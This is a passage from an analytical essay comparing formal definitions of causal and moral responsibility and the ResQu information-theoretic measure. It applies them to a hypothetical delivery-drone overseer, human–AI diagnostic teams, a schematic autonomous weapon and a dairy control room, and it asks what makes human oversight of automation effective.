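where *k* is the smallest number of changes to other variables that would make the outcome depend on the action alone. An action that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If she wins 6–5, each of her six voters could have changed the result, and each scores 1.

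A drone company could exploit this by adding reviewers, which lowers everybody's score even if they all look at the same uninformative picture. If eleven reviewers vote on each landing and all approve, each scores 1/6 for the injury, whereas a single overseer would score 1. Chockler and Halpern recommend the same property to engineers as a sign of fault tolerance, since nothing else can compensate when a part that scores 1 fails.

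The degree of responsibility assumes that the investigator knows all the facts. To allow for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which is the expected degree of responsibility across the situations that the person thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing of its side effects has blame 0 relative to what he believed, but a high degree of blame relative to what he would have believed if he had done the reading he should have.

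Both measures deliberately leave out intentions and the merits of the alternatives. They are therefore closer to causal than to moral responsibility.

### A reasonable chance to stay out of it

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, address moral responsibility directly. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she chose autonomously, her conduct was a causal factor, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. For causation they use the NESS test from law, which Porter and colleagues also adopt and which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. If three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger and any two would have been enough, each walker is a cause of the rescue because each is a necessary member of a sufficient pair.

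Braham and van Hees's main innovation concerns the opportunity to do otherwise. They give each action an *avoidance potential*, which is the number of situations, among those the person could reasonably expect, in which the action would not contribute to the outcome. A person is responsible for an outcome if she contributed to it and a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential. If two snipers fire at the same moment and both hit the victim's heart, neither could have saved him, because the other would have fired regardless. But each could have avoided being a cause of his death by not firing, so they hold both snipers responsible.

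People who act under pressure are not responsible if they had no reasonable alternative. A driver who hands over his car at gunpoint is not responsible for the bank robbery the thief commits with it, because nobody could reasonably demand that he refuse. An overseer who would lose her job for aborting might have a similar defence, though a weaker one. Braham and van Hees leave it to a separate moral theory to decide which alternatives are reasonable.

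They work in game theory, where everyone picks a strategy and the outcome follows in one step. This makes events in between hard to represent. They acknowledge that if one assassin poisons the victim and another had planned to shoot only if there was no poison, their test wrongly counts the second assassin's plan as a cause of the death.

### Blame as a difference in probability

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, return to causal models and ask how much the person could have lowered the chance of the outcome. For an action *a* and an alternative *a*′, they calculate

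δ = max(0, Pr(outcome if *a*) − Pr(outcome if *a*′))

and then discount it for the cost of the alternative:

blameworthiness = δ × (*N* − max(cost of *a*′ − cost of *a*, 0)) / *N*

The number *N* must exceed the cost of every available action, and a larger *N* makes cost matter less. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative action yields.

The discount explains why we do not blame Bob for failing to give up his own life to save Tom. It also reduces the overseer's blame. Suppose an abort costs her 4 units in lost bonus, approval costs her nothing, and *N* is 10. With a 10% hazard and a working veto, her blameworthiness for approving falls from 0.10 to 0.10 × 6/10 = 0.06. This seems fair to her, but it also means that a company can reduce its overseers' blame by punishing them for caution, without making the child any safer.

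Responsibility can be computed from the probabilities a person should have assigned, even if the person assigned different ones. If a drunk driver sincerely believes that he is unlikely to hit anyone, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would still use the probability he ought to have had. If an overseer assumed a 1% hazard because she never opened the company's manual, which gives it as 10%, investigators can use the 10%.

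They treat intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action not affected it. The overseer would have approved the landing even if it had posed no danger to the child, so she did not intend the injury, although she may be blameworthy for it.

Blameworthiness is harder to assign in groups. If every fisherman on a lake correctly expects the others to overfish, each one's blameworthiness is close to 0 because his own restraint would save few fish, even though the stock collapses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1, and then dividing that blameworthiness among them, but they leave the method of division to further research.

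### Combining the chance of harm with the chance of causing it

Braham and van Hees ask whether a person could have made it less likely that she would *cause* the outcome, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask whether she could have made the outcome itself less likely. Beckers uses both questions in his 2023 definition and ranks them.

Beckers begins with causation. Suppose two assassins fire, the faster bullet kills the victim, and the victim's fall takes him out of the path of the slower one. Only the faster assassin caused the death, and a chain of NESS steps from the shot to the hit to the death gives this result. But if the faster assassin holds his fire and the other one kills the victim, the same method wrongly counts holding fire as a cause of the death, since the second bullet hits partly because the first one did not. Beckers therefore adds a requirement that some alternative action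 would not have caused the outcome along the same route or part of it. Holding fire fails this requirement because firing would have killed the victim along part of the same route. He calls the resulting definition *counterfactual NESS*, or CNESS.

Under his definition, a person is responsible for an outcome if her action CNESS-caused it and, by her own beliefs, she had an alternative for which one of these was true:

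1. the outcome was more likely given her action than given the alternative; or
2. the outcome was equally likely either way, but her action was more likely than the alternative to cause it.

The ranking is based on a case in which a bomb has three detonators and two switches. One detonator works if switch 1 alone is on, another if switch 2 alone is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin controls switch 2 and believes there is a 0.6 probability that his colleague will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, his colleague leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes.

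| Switch 2 | Chance of an explosion | Chance that this choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 0.4 |
| Off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the assassin turns switch 2 on, the bomb is certain to explode, but his choice causes the explosion only if switch 1 is off, which has a probability of 0.4. If switch 1 is on, the third detonator sets off the bomb without his help. If he leaves switch 2 off, the bomb explodes only if switch 1 is on, which has a probability of 0.6. Two detonators then fire together, and one of them works only because switch 2 is off, so leaving it off is a cause of the explosion even though the bomb would have exploded anyway. NESS, CNESS and Halpern and Pearl's definition all give the same probabilities that his choice causes the explosion.

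By turning on his switch, the assassin therefore minimised his chance of causing the explosion. Under a rule based only on this chance, he would not be responsible, although he knowingly raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Beckers concludes that lowering the chance of the outcome must take priority over lowering the chance of causing it.

Beckers keeps the chance of causing the outcome as a tie-break because of cases like a firing squad. Each of ten trained marksmen believes that the prisoner will die whatever he does, so by his own estimate firing does not raise the probability of death. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition, nobody is then responsible for the death, which Beckers finds unacceptable. His tie-break makes those who fire responsible, because each could have avoided causing the death by holding his fire, without making it any more likely.

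The graded version adds the two differences together:

*d* = [Pr(outcome if *a*) − Pr(outcome if *a*″)] + α × max(0, Pr(*a* causes outcome) − Pr(*a*″ causes outcome))

Here *a*″ is the option that makes the outcome least likely and, if several options tie, the one least likely to cause it. α is the weight given to causing the outcome in its own right, and Beckers does not fix its value. The bomber scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, because the second difference is negative and is not counted.

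### A veto that works and a veto that does not

Take the drone with a hazard probability of 0.10, ignore costs, and suppose the overseer knows how her controls work. She approves, the child is there, and the drone injures the child.

If her veto works, the equations given earlier apply. Changing her approval to an abort would have prevented the injury with no other changes, so *k* is 0 and Chockler and Halpern's score is 1. The chance of injury is 0.10 if she approves and 0 if she aborts, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score is 0.10. The chance that her choice causes an injury is also 0.10 if she approves and 0 if she aborts, so Beckers's score is 0.10 + 0.10α.

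Now suppose that the autopilot would certainly land whatever she pressed. Let *F* be 1 if the company has set the drone to land regardless, and let ∨ stand for "or". The landing equation becomes

*L* = *A* ∨ *F*

with *F* = 1. One change, from *F* = 1 to *F* = 0, would make her approval decisive, so Chockler and Halpern's score is 1/2. The chance of injury is 0.10 whether she approves or aborts, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score is 0. Beckers's first term is also 0. But her approval still has a 0.10 chance of being a cause of an injury and an abort has none, which leaves 0.10α.

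| Definition | Veto works | Autopilot lands anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern, degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, degree of blameworthiness | 0.10 | 0 |
| Beckers, degree of responsibility | 0.10 + 0.10α | 0.10α |

Braham and van Hees, who do not measure degrees, would hold her responsible in both cases if aborting was a reasonable option.

The score of 1/2 is a poor guide to blame. It reflects that one other condition was enough for the landing, and it does not depend on whether the overseer could have protected the child. A score of zero fits the control condition much better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend it with the example of a man who votes for a candidate the army would have installed anyway. They think it reasonable that he has no blameworthiness for the result if the army was certain to succeed, but they add that such certainty is rare.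 If the drone ignored aborts only 95% of the time, an abort would leave a 0.095 chance of injury, and the overseer's score for approving would be 0.005.

Assigning zero responsibility is less attractive when everyone involved can claim it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) gives the example of two factories that each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, where a release by either breaks the limit. Neither factory can ensure on its own that the limit holds, so if responsibility requires the power to prevent the outcome, neither is responsible, even when both release their stocks. Beckers's tie-break avoids this result, and it has some merit, because an overseer who approves the drone's landing knowing that it will land anyway has still endorsed the landing for no good reason.

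But α measures only the overseer's participation. Pressing a button that does nothing would lower her score to 0 and leave the child's risk at 10%. Refusing to take part can even do harm. McHugh (2020) points out in *Moral Responsibility* that a person can sometimes do the deed with less harm than whoever would do it otherwise. Suppose that approving the landing would let the overseer guide the drone to the edge of the lawn and cut the risk from 10% to 6%. Braham and van Hees's condition, as Beckers restates it, favours an abort, because then she causes nothing. On Beckers's own definition, she is not responsible if she approves, because she chose the option that made an injury least likely. Beckers's ranking is clearly better here.

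So far the overseer has known that her veto was powerless. The scores change if the company disconnected her abort button without telling her, because Beckers's method and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's both use what a person believed or should have believed. She reasonably believes that an abort would have stopped the drone, so her blameworthiness is 0.10 and Beckers's score is 0.10 + 0.10α, exactly as if the button had worked. These scores are defensible as a judgement of her character, since she was willing to expose a child to that risk, but they are badly wrong as a measure of her control. Investigators can correct this by calculating δ twice, once with her beliefs and once with the real equations. They get 0.10 and 0, and the difference shows that the company had misled her about her power.

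Timing raises another problem. Suppose the drone lands on its own a second before her approval reaches it. Her approval then caused nothing, so she would not be responsible for the injury under Chockler and Halpern's definition or Beckers's. Her approval would still count as a cause under Braham and van Hees's test, but only because their one-step games cannot represent that the drone landed first. McHugh describes a similar case, in which two committee members vote down a proposal, the secretary reads one vote and never opens the other envelope, and the company goes bankrupt. The member whose vote went unread seems as responsible as the other. One solution is to hold such people responsible only for the attempt. McHugh also considers requiring only that the person might have contributed, for all she knew. That would treat the late approval like a punctual one, but it would give up the principle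 that people are responsible only for outcomes they caused.

### Errors in human–AI teams

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) extends Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach to teams in which the machine decides most cases and refers the rest to a person. For example, a drone company might let the autopilot act on its own when it estimates the hazard at below 2%, in which case it lands, or above 30%, in which case it aborts, and have it consult the overseer in between.

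They first compare the mixed team with a person deciding every case alone. They treat the increase in the probability of error as the blameworthiness of using the team, and discount it for the savings. They then sort individual errors by whether a person deciding alone would have made the same error and whether the machine asked for help. They call an error inevitable if the person would also have made it, and avoidable otherwise.

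The method was tested on 5,863 chest X-rays. A simple neural network checked them for pneumonia and passed uncertain cases to a stronger network, ResNet-18, which stood in for a doctor.

| Error | Did the machine ask? | Who is responsible | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitable | Yes | The human | 2 |
| Inevitable | No | The AI and the designer of the rule for asking | 83 |
| Avoidable | No | The AI and the designer of the rule for asking | 73 |

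The stand-in for the doctor was therefore responsible for 2 errors out of 158. The F1 score fell from 0.896 for the stronger network alone to 0.831 for the team. This score combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that were right with the share of pneumonia cases found.

The 83 unflagged errors resemble the powerless veto, because asking for help would not have changed the result. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin assign responsibility for them anyway, because they hold that a machine should always consider whether a human might help. This makes sense for the designer, who had to choose the rule without knowing which requests for help would be useless, but less sense for the AI, which on most accounts cannot bear moral responsibility. In practice, the designer would have to answer for all 156 errors.

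A designer could avoid this by making the machine ask about everything. The human would then have made every remaining error too, and would be responsible for all of them. The scheme assumes that people judge as well when reviewing many requests as when deciding at their own pace, but an overseer with thirty drones does not. Without a limit on requests, the scheme could create a moral crumple zone, which it seems designed to prevent.

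In another trial, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin replaced one of two human essay graders with GPT-4. Agreement with the original grades was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they report the shortfall, 0.522, as the team's blameworthiness. This measure treats every departure from the original human grades as a fault, including any where GPT-4 was right.

### Who draws the model

All these calculations start from a model that somebody has drawn, and a different drawing can change the verdict. Suppose the company's engineers describe the powerless veto in more detail. They add a variable *O* for an override that fires only after an abort, with ¬ standing for "not":

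*O* = *F* ∧ ¬*A*

*L* = *A* ∨ *O*

The drone behaves exactly as before. In the accident, the overseer approved, so the override did not fire and *O* was 0. Chockler and Halpern's definition allows investigators to hold *O* at 0 while changing her approval to an abort. The drone then stays in the air, so her approval is decisive without any other change, and her score rises from 1/2 to 1.

Chockler and Halpern also found that the score depends on the model in their rock-throwing example. If Suzy and Billy both throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, her score is 1/2 in a simple model and 1 in a model that records whose rock hit. They suggest excluding unreasonable settings, such as one in which Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses for no reason. Excluding settings in which the override fails to fire returns the overseer's score to 1/2, but somebody has to decide which settings are unreasonable.

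Beckers's score is 0.10α under both drawings of the drone, but the verdict of his definition can also depend on how a case is modelled. In a case from Beckers (2019), in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, Jones injects a patient he dislikes with a medicine, knowing that the patient is allergic to it and will die. Unknown to Jones, the patient has a fatal disease that only this medicine treats, so he would have died without the injection as well. Halpern and Pearl's definition does not count the injection as a cause if the model goes straight from "no injection" to death, but it does if the modeller adds an intermediate event, such as a gunman who shoots the patient when Jones does not inject him. Beckers used this reversal to criticise Halpern and Pearl, but the CNESS definition he later adopted reverses in the same way. Without the gunman, not injecting leads to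 death along part of the route that injecting takes, so the injection fails his added requirement. With the gunman in the model, the two routes differ and the injection meets the requirement.

Defenders of these definitions mostly accept that verdicts depend on the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that people may disagree about the right model, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes its score as a "graded, model-relative responsibility measure". Braham and van Hees reply that dependence on a model does not make a verdict arbitrary. If a neighbour promises to water a plant and forgets, the Queen of England also failed to water it, but nobody asking about the broken promise would include her in the model. The question being investigated determines much of what belongs in the model, and investigators can be asked to justify the rest.

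They also note that a wider model may assign responsibility to people who have none in a narrower one. In the drone case, suppose that overseers with a working veto would abort half of these landings. The chance of injury would then be 0.05, and the company raises it to 0.10 by disabling the veto. If the model includes that decision, the company's blameworthiness is 0.05, while that of the overseer who knew her veto was disabled is 0. A model that starts when the picture appears on her screen leaves the company out. Her lawyer can object to this omission if the equations are written down and she can find out how the drone works, which the company already knows.

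### Control as an assumption

Beckers lists control as one of the conditions for responsibility but assumes that it always holds. He thinks this assumption is harmless for a machine, because he counts any action that results from the correct operation of its program as under its control. Braham and van Hees likewise assume that people choose autonomously, in a weak sense that includes giving in to a threat.

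Disputes about a human overseer are usually over whether she had control. A modeller who gives *A* the values "approve" and "abort" has already assumed that the overseer could do either. But she may have had less than three seconds to look at the picture, or a display that marked the lawn as safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, circumstances can limit a person's alternatives so severely, without removing them all, that praise and blame are no longer appropriate. A variable with two values cannot represent how limited the overseer's alternatives were.

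The definitions offer partial remedies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can count time and mental effort as costs, and Braham and van Hees's can rule out alternatives that nobody could reasonably demand. A modeller can also include the option "inspect the picture properly" only when there was time for it. Each remedy works only if someone has first found out how much control the overseer had, by timing her or studying her workload, because the calculation needs that finding as an input to produce a score.

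### Size

The drone model has five variables, but a model of a whole delivery service could have thousands, and exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Checking every setting of thirty yes-or-no variables would involve more than a billion combinations. Even with only yes-or-no variables, deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With more values per variable the problem is harder still, and Chockler and Halpern show that computing degrees of responsibility is at least as hard.

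Blameworthiness is easier to compute because it needs only probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the time required grows only polynomially with the number of situations the agent considers possible. This is of limited help because thirty independent uncertainties already produce a billion situations. Their stronger argument is that only a few outcomes usually matter to a decision, which keeps some of the hard calculations small. Braham and van Hees add that people can often reach the right verdict by rules of thumb, without working through the whole definition.

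These replies are convincing for a single accident. Investigators can treat the autopilot's neural network as one variable, "proposes landing", and ignore its millions of weights. But the causal model then does not show why the autopilot proposed that spot, so it cannot distinguish the responsibility of the engineer who chose the training data from that of the engineer who chose the cheaper camera. A score for one accident also does not show how much influence the overseer has over thousands of landings, which other researchers measure with entropy.

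## Measuring how much the human contributes

An engineer who is still designing the drone service may have to choose between two cameras or decide whether to show overseers the autopilot's advice. She has no accident to analyse, but she wants to know how much an overseer will affect thousands of future landings. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a measure for this.

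They found Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility unsuitable because it applies to one known set of actions with one known outcome. A designer needs an average over future cases, in which sensors make errors and gardens differ. Unlike voters, people and machines also seldom act independently; the overseer's decision, for example, depends partly on information from the autopilot.

A designer also can't use formal authority to measure how much the human contributes. The company may give the overseer the final say on every landing, but she may still change very little, because the autopilot is usually right or because she has no other information. She would then have a lot of role responsibility but little causal responsibility.

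### Entropy and the human share

The measure comes from information theory, where *entropy* is the amount of uncertainty in a variable. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. Entropy is the average surprise over all the outcomes:

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A drone that lands nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict, and a drone that always lands has an entropy of 0.

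*Conditional entropy*, H(*X* | *Y*), is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Y*. Let *Y* be the autopilot's advice and *X* the overseer's decision. If she always follows the advice, anyone who knows it also knows her decision, and H(*X* | *Y*) is 0. If she ignores the advice, knowing it does not help predict her decision, and H(*X* | *Y*) equals H(*X*).

Douer and Meyer define the human's share of responsibility for an outcome *Z* as the uncertainty left in *Z* once we know everything the machine did, divided by the total uncertainty in *Z*:

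share = H(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / H(*Z*)

Here *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's sensor readings, *Y*ₐ is its analysis of them and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. Under the assumption that nothing else inside the system adds noise, any remaining uncertainty must come from the person. The human share is 1 if the outcome is independent of the machine's variables and 0 if they fully determine it. When the person makes the final decision and receives only a recommendation from the machine, the formula reduces to H(*X* | *Y*) / H(*X*).

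Suppose the autopilot recommends landing in 80% of gardens and aborting in the rest, and the overseer can overrule either recommendation. One overseer follows each kind of recommendation 95% of the time, and another does so 99% of the time.

| | Follows 95% of advice | Follows 99% of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Drone lands | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Total uncertainty, H(*X*) | 0.778 bits | 0.734 bits |
| Uncertainty left, H(*X* \| *Y*) | 0.286 bits | 0.081 bits |
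| Human share | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Both have the same authority, but the first has more than three times the share of the second. She departed from the advice in only 5% of cases, but her share is 0.37 because rare departures are hard to predict. The share does not measure the proportion of landings she decided.

### A weapon with a human in the loop

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified autonomous weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or as "noise", such as a civilian vehicle. An operator then decides whether to engage. They modelled the operator and the weapon's classifier with signal detection theory, a standard account of how well an observer can tell two kinds of thing apart.

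In this account, each object produces a reading, and the observer reports a target when the reading is above a threshold. Targets produce higher readings on average, but the bell curves for targets and non-targets overlap, so some errors are unavoidable. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the observer's *sensitivity*, *d*′. With a neutral threshold, an observer with a *d*′ of 1 classifies 69% of each kind correctly, and one with a *d*′ of 2.3 classifies 87% correctly. The threshold is separate from sensitivity and depends on how common targets are and how bad each kind of error would be.

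Douer and Meyer set the share of targets at 20% and varied both sensitivities from 0.6 to 3. They assumed that the operator and the classifier observe different, uncorrelated properties of the object and weigh errors the same way. They also assumed that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the classifier is. She therefore needs less evidence of her own to call an object a target when the classifier labels it a target, and more when the classifier labels it noise.

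Under these assumptions, the operator's share always falls as the machine's sensitivity rises and grows as her own does. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, her share is below 20%, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, her share is close to 0%. If she is more than three times as sensitive as the machine, her share is nearly 100%. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% if their sensitivity is high and 60–80% if it is low, because a poor machine adds little to what she can see for herself.

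The operator's share rises when she and the designers disagree about how bad different errors are. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10% when their thresholds match but 40–50% when the thresholds differ by more than tenfold. She then has good reason to rely on her own less accurate perception, because the machine's advice is based on the designers' priorities. Similarly, a drone overseer who cares more about children than the autopilot's designers did should overrule the autopilot more often.

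Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". Their schematic weapon complied with the American and British policies of the time, yet its operator might contribute almost nothing and still be blamed. They also found that the operator's share of the contribution was the same whether the operator had to authorise each engagement or could only abort it, because the information flows in the same way. This result does not account for the time available to respond, which matters a great deal when an overseer has eight seconds.

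Douer and Meyer expect future weapons to outperform people at many critical tasks, including telling combatants from civilians. States could then let the weapons operate alone, or limit their use and give up some performance. Adding an operator to a far superior machine may do no more than satisfy a rule that requires one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) shares this worry but reaches a different policy conclusion. It calls for limits on where AI may be used, and then for a human in the loop in every safety-critical use, with enough knowledge, training and support to challenge the machine. In Douer and Meyer's terms, training raises the operator's sensitivity. If hers rises from 1 to 1.5 while the machine's stays at 2.5, the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to hers falls from 2.5 to about 1.7 and her share rises. She loses this gain if the next version of the machine is much better.

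The drone overseer is in a worse position than the operator in the model because her picture comes from the same camera that the autopilot uses. Douer and Meyer advise designers to give people something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

The calculations for the weapon show what a perfectly rational person would contribute. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how closely real people match that ideal. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors. In each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a classification system's verdict. Participants gained a point for a correct answer, lost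 one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

The researchers gave half the participants an easy task (*d*′ = 2.3) and half a hard one (*d*′ = 1) by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Each participant did 100 trials with a good system (*d*′ = 2.3) and 100 with a poor one (*d*′ = 1). The researchers calculated the measured share from the last 50 trials with each system, after participants had had time to learn.

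| Person | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two good systems. The first had a threshold that suited the participants' payoffs. The second had a threshold that favored catching defects so strongly that it also flagged 65% of the intact items. The predicted human share was 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%. As the theory implies, people relied much less on a capable system when its threshold didn't suit their payoffs.

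Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and average measured shares was 0.98. This is strong evidence that the model ranks situations correctly, but weaker evidence that its figures are accurate, because a correlation can be high even when some predictions are badly off. The predictions were far too low both times a poor judge worked with a good system that shared their priorities. These participants overestimated their own ability. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the good system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so their extra share of responsibility made the results worse than if they had always obeyed the light.

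The same thing happens outside this laboratory. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues, who surveyed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them did help when the AI was no better than the people.

Participants also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with the hard task gave themselves 2.5 with the good system and 4.3 with the poor one. Those with the easy task gave themselves 3.9 and 4.9. Average felt and measured responsibility were closely correlated (0.94). But how responsible participants felt depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. A company that praises its autopilot to new overseers may therefore make them feel less responsible, regardless of how much they contribute.

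Most of the participants were engineering students, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Someone supervising a drone who aborts a landing rarely finds out whether the landing site was clear, so she has less chance to learn how much to trust the autopilot.

People who watch a task may judge responsibility differently from those who do it. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), 30 students did the hard task while 30 others watched. With the good system, the human's measured share was 49%, again far above the predicted 12%. Those doing the task rated their responsibility at 4.5 with the poor system and 2.5 with the good one. The observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, so their ratings depended less on the quality of the system.

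Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found a sharper disagreement at an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts a flush with detergent. A faulty sensor sends a false report about once a month across 30 tanks, so 99.975% of reports are true. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels, and climbing up to check costs 750 in lost production. The operators thought they could judge correctly 90% of the time whether a tank was empty. Even at that accuracy, when an operator believes there is milk left, there is a 99.775% chance that the tank is empty, so checking has an expected cost of about 748 shekels and flushing about 11. He should therefore always flush when the sensor reports an empty tank, which makes his share 0.

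The researchers then described to interviewees an operator who complied with a false report and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the scenario had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave similar answers. Douer and colleagues compare this to a known bias, in which observers blame a person's character and overlook the situation. They call the interviews anecdotal because they interviewed only one person in each job.

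The managers had a stronger case than one would infer from the score of 0. In the story, the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours, so a report that it was already empty was far more suspect than the average report. The managers complained that the operator had not called the supervisor to ask. The 0 is right as an average over all reports, but it is not enough to judge whether the operator should have called about this one.

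### Random dissent and careful agreement

An overseer could get a perfect score without looking at any of the gardens, by tossing a coin. If she lands the drone when the coin comes up heads and aborts when it comes up tails, her decisions are independent of the autopilot, so her share is 1.

The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Suppose the autopilot recommends landing in 800 of 1,000 gardens, and a child is hidden in 80 of those 800. One overseer reverses 5% of all recommendations at random. On average, she prevents 4 of the 80 dangerous landings and lands the drone in ten gardens that the autopilot had rejected. A second overseer has her own heat-sensing camera. She also reverses 5% of recommendations, but she aborts 40 landings where she has found a child and lands in ten rejected gardens that she has checked are clear. Both overseers have a share of 0.37, because the formula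 includes only how often their decisions differ from the advice, regardless of whether those decisions are right.

The opposite problem arises when a careful overseer studies every picture and rightly agrees with an excellent autopilot. Her share is close to 0, the same as that of a colleague who approves every recommendation without looking at the pictures. Because the share falls as the autopilot improves, a company could raise its overseers' shares by installing a worse one.

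Douer and Meyer can answer part of this. They measure a person's unique contribution, meaning what she adds beyond what the machine would have done anyway, so someone who agrees with the machine after careful thought adds nothing unique to the outcome. They also state that they don't recommend or criticise any way of involving people. On this reading, a designer should compare a person's share with the share a rational person would have, rather than treat a high share as an achievement. The participants who scored 46% where 12% was best were relying on themselves too much.

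A later paper deals more directly with the careful overseer. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, give two measures for a single past event. The first compares three estimates of the probability of, say, a hidden child: one from the machine's information alone, one from the person's alone, and one that combines them. With *D* as a distance between probability distributions,

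contribution = *D*(combined, machine) / [*D*(combined, machine) + *D*(combined, person)]

If the overseer's own evidence and the autopilot's support the same conclusion equally strongly, her contribution is 0.5. If she has not looked at the picture, the combined estimate is the autopilot's alone and her contribution is 0. The measure therefore distinguishes the careful overseer from the newspaper reader, if investigators can find out what each of them saw.

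The second measure is how reasonable the person's action was. In Douer and Meyer's example, a system reports a signal, but the person sees strong evidence against it, rejects the report and turns out to be wrong. The probability of a signal is 72% based on the system's information, 1% based on the person's and 8% based on both. The person contributes 79% of the information, and rejecting the report is entirely reasonable because the expected value is 7.6 points for rejecting it and −8.4 for accepting it. So investigators can find that someone contributed most of the information behind a bad outcome and still acted reasonably.

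The reasonableness score is *e* raised to the expected value of the chosen action, divided by *e* raised to the expected value of the best one, so it depends on the units used. In one case the worse option scores 78%, but multiplying all the values by ten would lower its score to under 10%. A company would have to justify both the values and their scale before using such a score against an overseer.

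### Stable conditions and full knowledge

The original measure assumes that the person and the machine behave the same way throughout, and that the analyst knows the relevant probabilities. A drone service violates the first assumption because its autopilot keeps learning and its overseers get tired. Suppose an overseer follows 90% of the autopilot's advice in the first half of her shift and all of it in the second. Over the whole shift she follows 95%, which gives her a share of 0.37. That figure hides a drop from 0.57 in the first half to 0 in the second, when nobody was checking the autopilot.

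Douer and Meyer acknowledge this limit and suggest repeating the calculation at different times, restricting it to stable periods and testing how much the result changes with the inputs. Often a designer needs only a rough idea of whether the machine is twice or three times as good as the person. This advice is reasonable for comparing two designs, but less so for a machine that changes every week.

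The analyst must also choose which cases to include. Suppose the autopilot rejects 20% of gardens and aborts those landings by itself, consulting the overseer only before landing in the others. She approves 95% of the landings it proposes. Her share is 0.29 if the analyst includes all the gardens. If the analyst includes only the proposals she reviews, the autopilot's advice is always "land", so all the variation in the outcome comes from her and her share is 1. A company that wanted to present its overseers as fully in charge could choose the second calculation.

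### Influence and control

The share measures how much a person influences outcomes in ordinary cases. Control also includes what she could do if something went wrong. For example, a lifeguard may spend a whole summer without entering the water and still be able to save a swimmer.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes this distinction in causal terms, between people who are a necessary link in every decision and people who stand outside the decision and can step in to correct it. It defines an overseer as someone who is prepared and able to intervene in a way that substantially reduces the risks. Someone who has to click "approve" each time, and does so without judgement, is therefore a necessary link but not an overseer. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for effective oversight: access to the relevant knowledge, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.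 Causal power here means the ability to intervene, whether or not the person uses it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts oversight as effective only if it makes harm rarer or less severe, including harm from the human's own interventions. By this standard, the coin-tosser does not provide effective oversight despite her perfect score, and neither do the inspectors who did worse than the light they were overruling.

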